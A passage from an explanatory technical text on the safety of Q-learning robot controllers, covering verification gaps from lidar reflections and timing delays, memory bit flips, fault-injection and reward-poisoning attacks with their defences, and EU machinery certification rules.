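| Ten verified | 10 of 100 runs | 36 of 100 runs |
| Two not verified | 1 of 20 runs | 12 of 20 runs |

The verified property allowed no crashes, so even one crash means that the model was incomplete. The model didn't account for reflection. It assumed that every laser beam returned the correct distance, but when a beam bounces off a shiny surface, the lidar may report open space where there is a wall. One verified controller crashed in all ten runs with the shiny surfaces uncovered.

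Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification is strongly correlated with safe behaviour when the environment resembles the model. Their runs with the surfaces covered support this only weakly, because the two unverified controllers crashed slightly less often than the verified ones. With the surfaces uncovered, one unverified controller also did better than four of the verified ones.

The team reproduced the problem in simulation by removing five beams near the turn. One of the verified controllers was safe in only 24% of simulated runs, and another in 83%. An engineer who knows about the reflections can therefore add missing beams to the model and verify again, but the team could not train a controller that handled missing beams reliably.

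### Late commands

A model's assumptions about the robot's timing can also be wrong. In the Simplex example, the decision module lets a robot moving towards a wall at 2 m/s accelerate if the wall is at least 1.31 m away, because the robot can still stop in time if it brakes at the next decision, 0.1 s later.

But the brake command may take another 0.05 seconds to reach the wheels. If the motor keeps accelerating the robot until then, the robot covers 0.31 m and reaches 2.15 m/s before it starts to brake. It then needs 1.16 m to stop, or 1.47 m in total. A robot that started accelerating 1.31 m from the wall hits it at about 0.8 m/s, although the decision module and the fallback both worked as designed.

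The engineer can account for delay by measuring the longest delay on the actual hardware, adding a margin, and using the result in the proof. If the main computer freezes, a watchdog timer can apply the brakes when no new command arrives in time.

### Faults in the table's memory

A correct table can become dangerous if a single bit of memory changes. In the ledge table for a penalty of 20, the Q-values in N1 are −5.79 for Forward and −4.2 for Away. If the sign bit of −5.79 flips, the value becomes +5.79 and the robot goes forward. Its fall risk rises from 0 to 0.1 per crossing, or a 65% chance of falling within ten crossings.

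Wan, Anwar and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems*, studied such faults in simulated robots that had to cross a grid while avoiding obstacles. They flipped random bits in Q-tables and neural networks, both during and after training. A flip that affected only a single reading of a value barely changed the finished policy's success rate, because the robot could usually recover from one wrong move. Flips in stored values did much more harm because they affected every later reading. A wrong move is more dangerous on the ledge than on their grid, since a single one in N1 causes a fall with probability 0.1.

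During training, bit flips did little damage if they were rare and early. Late flips were worse, and the Q-tables needed about twice as many episodes to recover as the neural networks. Learners could often adapt to bits permanently stuck at 0 or 1, for example by finding a route around an affected cell. *FRL-FI* (2022) extends such experiments to 12 robots that learn a shared policy.

Wan and colleagues propose two low-overhead defences. During training, the learner explores more after a sudden drop in reward to relearn the damaged values. This prevented most of the harm in simulation, but a physical robot would need a shield while it explored. After training, a program ignores any value more than 10% outside the range of the original values. In tests on neural networks, this doubled the success rate in the grid.

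A range check would catch the +5.79 on the ledge, because all the original values lie between −5.79 and −1. But it can miss smaller changes that are just as dangerous. In the standard 32-bit format, one flipped bit can change Away's value in N1 from −4.2 to −6.2, which is within the 10% margin but makes Forward the preferred action.

For a finished table, a checksum is more reliable. This is a short number computed from all the entries, and it almost always changes when the table does. If the robot recomputes the checksum before every crossing, a corrupted entry can affect at most the crossing during which it changes. Error-correcting memory can also repair single flipped bits, but Wan and colleagues point out that it needs hardware and energy that small robots may not have.

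### Deliberate hardware faults

Someone with physical access to a robot can cause such faults on purpose. Slooff, Etim and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning*, briefly disturbed the power supply or clock signal of a chip running Q-learning. This changed rewards, table entries and the actions it selected. The attacks were easier than they would be in practice because the chip signalled when the targeted calculation was about to start.

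Some faults produced NaN ("not a number"), the value computers use for undefined results. Any test of whether one value is larger than another comes out false if either is NaN. A program for the ledge might start with Forward and switch to Away only if Away's value is larger. If either value is NaN, the program never switches, so the robot goes forward. If the program starts with Away instead, the same fault is harmless. Putting the safest action first therefore has no downside and removes one way for a corrupted table to cause a fall.

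Infinite values can spread through the table if the controller keeps learning. The Q-learning update takes the highest value in the next state, so an infinite value there makes the entry for the current action infinite too. Later updates can't lower it, because any fraction of infinity is still infinity. In a simulated traffic-light controller, a single infinite entry raised the accumulated waiting time from about 133 seconds to about 19,500. The fault spread to only about 20 of the table's 512 entries, but the controller kept using those entries while the junction was congested, and it did not recover in 100 episodes.

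Slooff and colleagues also tested a version that stores three copies of the table and takes a majority vote. In 200 attacks on the traffic controller's updates, the vote corrected all 72 detected faults. The other 128 attacks halted the device. On a robot, a halt is safe only if the motors stop when the computer does. The vote can't correct a false reward, because all three copies learn from the same reward.

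A checksum on the table doesn't catch faults in the choice of action. Some attacks on a grid-world controller made the chip select the same wrong action almost every time without changing the table. A post-posed shield on a separate chip could block that action if it was unsafe, but a preemptive shield could not, because it only supplies the list of allowed actions before the choice.

### Poisoned rewards and false readings

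An attacker without access to the chip may still be able to corrupt the policy through reward poisoning, which means changing the rewards that the learner receives during training. On the ledge with a penalty of 20, the Q-values of the two actions in N1 differ by 1.59. If the attacker raises the reward for Forward there by 1.6 on every try, Q-learning converges to a table that takes Forward in N1, and the fall risk is 0.1.

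Model checking after training exposes this danger because it uses transition probabilities, not rewards. But the model has to come from a source that the attacker could not change. If the engineer estimates the model from a training log, and the attacker has removed the falls from that log, the check will miss them.

After deployment, an attacker can also manipulate what the robot observes, for example by placing something in front of a sensor. This can be much more dangerous than random errors because the attacker chooses when the errors happen. One false reading per crossing, always in N1, gives the perfect table a fall risk of 0.1, about 16 times the risk from random errors in 5% of visits. If the attacker makes every near cell look like a far one, the risk is 0.271, the same as for a robot that always goes forward.

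Scarbro and Mangal's guarantee holds against an attacker only while the error rates stay within the measured intervals. An attacker who can force a misreading every time raises the error rate to 1, far above the interval's upper end of 0.113 in the ledge example.

The table shows whether three kinds of protection still work after each attack, assuming the model is correct and the attacker has not changed the shield.

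| Attack | Model check after training | Shield using the robot's sensor | Shield with its own trusted sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned rewards in training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Changes to the table after the check | No | Yes | Yes |
| False readings in use | No | No | Yes |

An attacker can poison the Q-table so that a robot with a Wait action never leaves N1, even if the robot has a shield with trusted inputs.

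### Learning after certification

A robot that keeps learning can make its own table unsafe without any fault or attack. In N3, the certified ledge table has a cost of 3 for Forward and 2 for Away. If the learning rate is 0.5 and the robot tries Forward once without slipping, the cost of Forward drops to 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. A second try without slipping lowers it to 1.5, so the robot now prefers Forward, and the fall risk of the greedy policy rises from 0 to 0.01. The probability of two tries in a row without slipping is 0.81. The certificate does not cover the changed table.

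An absolute shield remains valid, and it would have stopped the robot from trying Forward in N3. Without a shield, the robot can keep using the certified table while it learns in a separate copy. A program then needs to repeat the model check only when a state's greedy action changes, since other changes to the values don't affect what the robot does.

In the European Union, learning also affects how manufacturers must certify a machine. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of Regulation 2023/1230, lists six categories of machinery and components that need independent third-party assessment. One category is components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and whose behaviour is wholly or partly "self-evolving". According to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety and health at work, the Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, although the rules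 for assessment bodies have applied since January 2024.

Intertek (2025) says a trained component can count as "self-evolving" even if it has stopped learning, because its behaviour developed through training. This would include a frozen Q-table that performs a safety function. However, this is one company's interpretation, and Intertek's business is testing and certification.

The category concerns components that ensure safety functions, so it may matter which part of the robot performs them. If a fixed shield computed from a model keeps the robot on the ledge, and the Q-table only chooses among the actions the shield allows, one can reasonably argue that the table is not a safety component. The argument is much weaker if the shield learns from data while the robot operates.

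The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the Regulation defines "substantial modification" and will require those who modify machinery to assess the risk. A manufacturer that sends new Q-tables to robots already in use would therefore need to determine whether the update counts as one.
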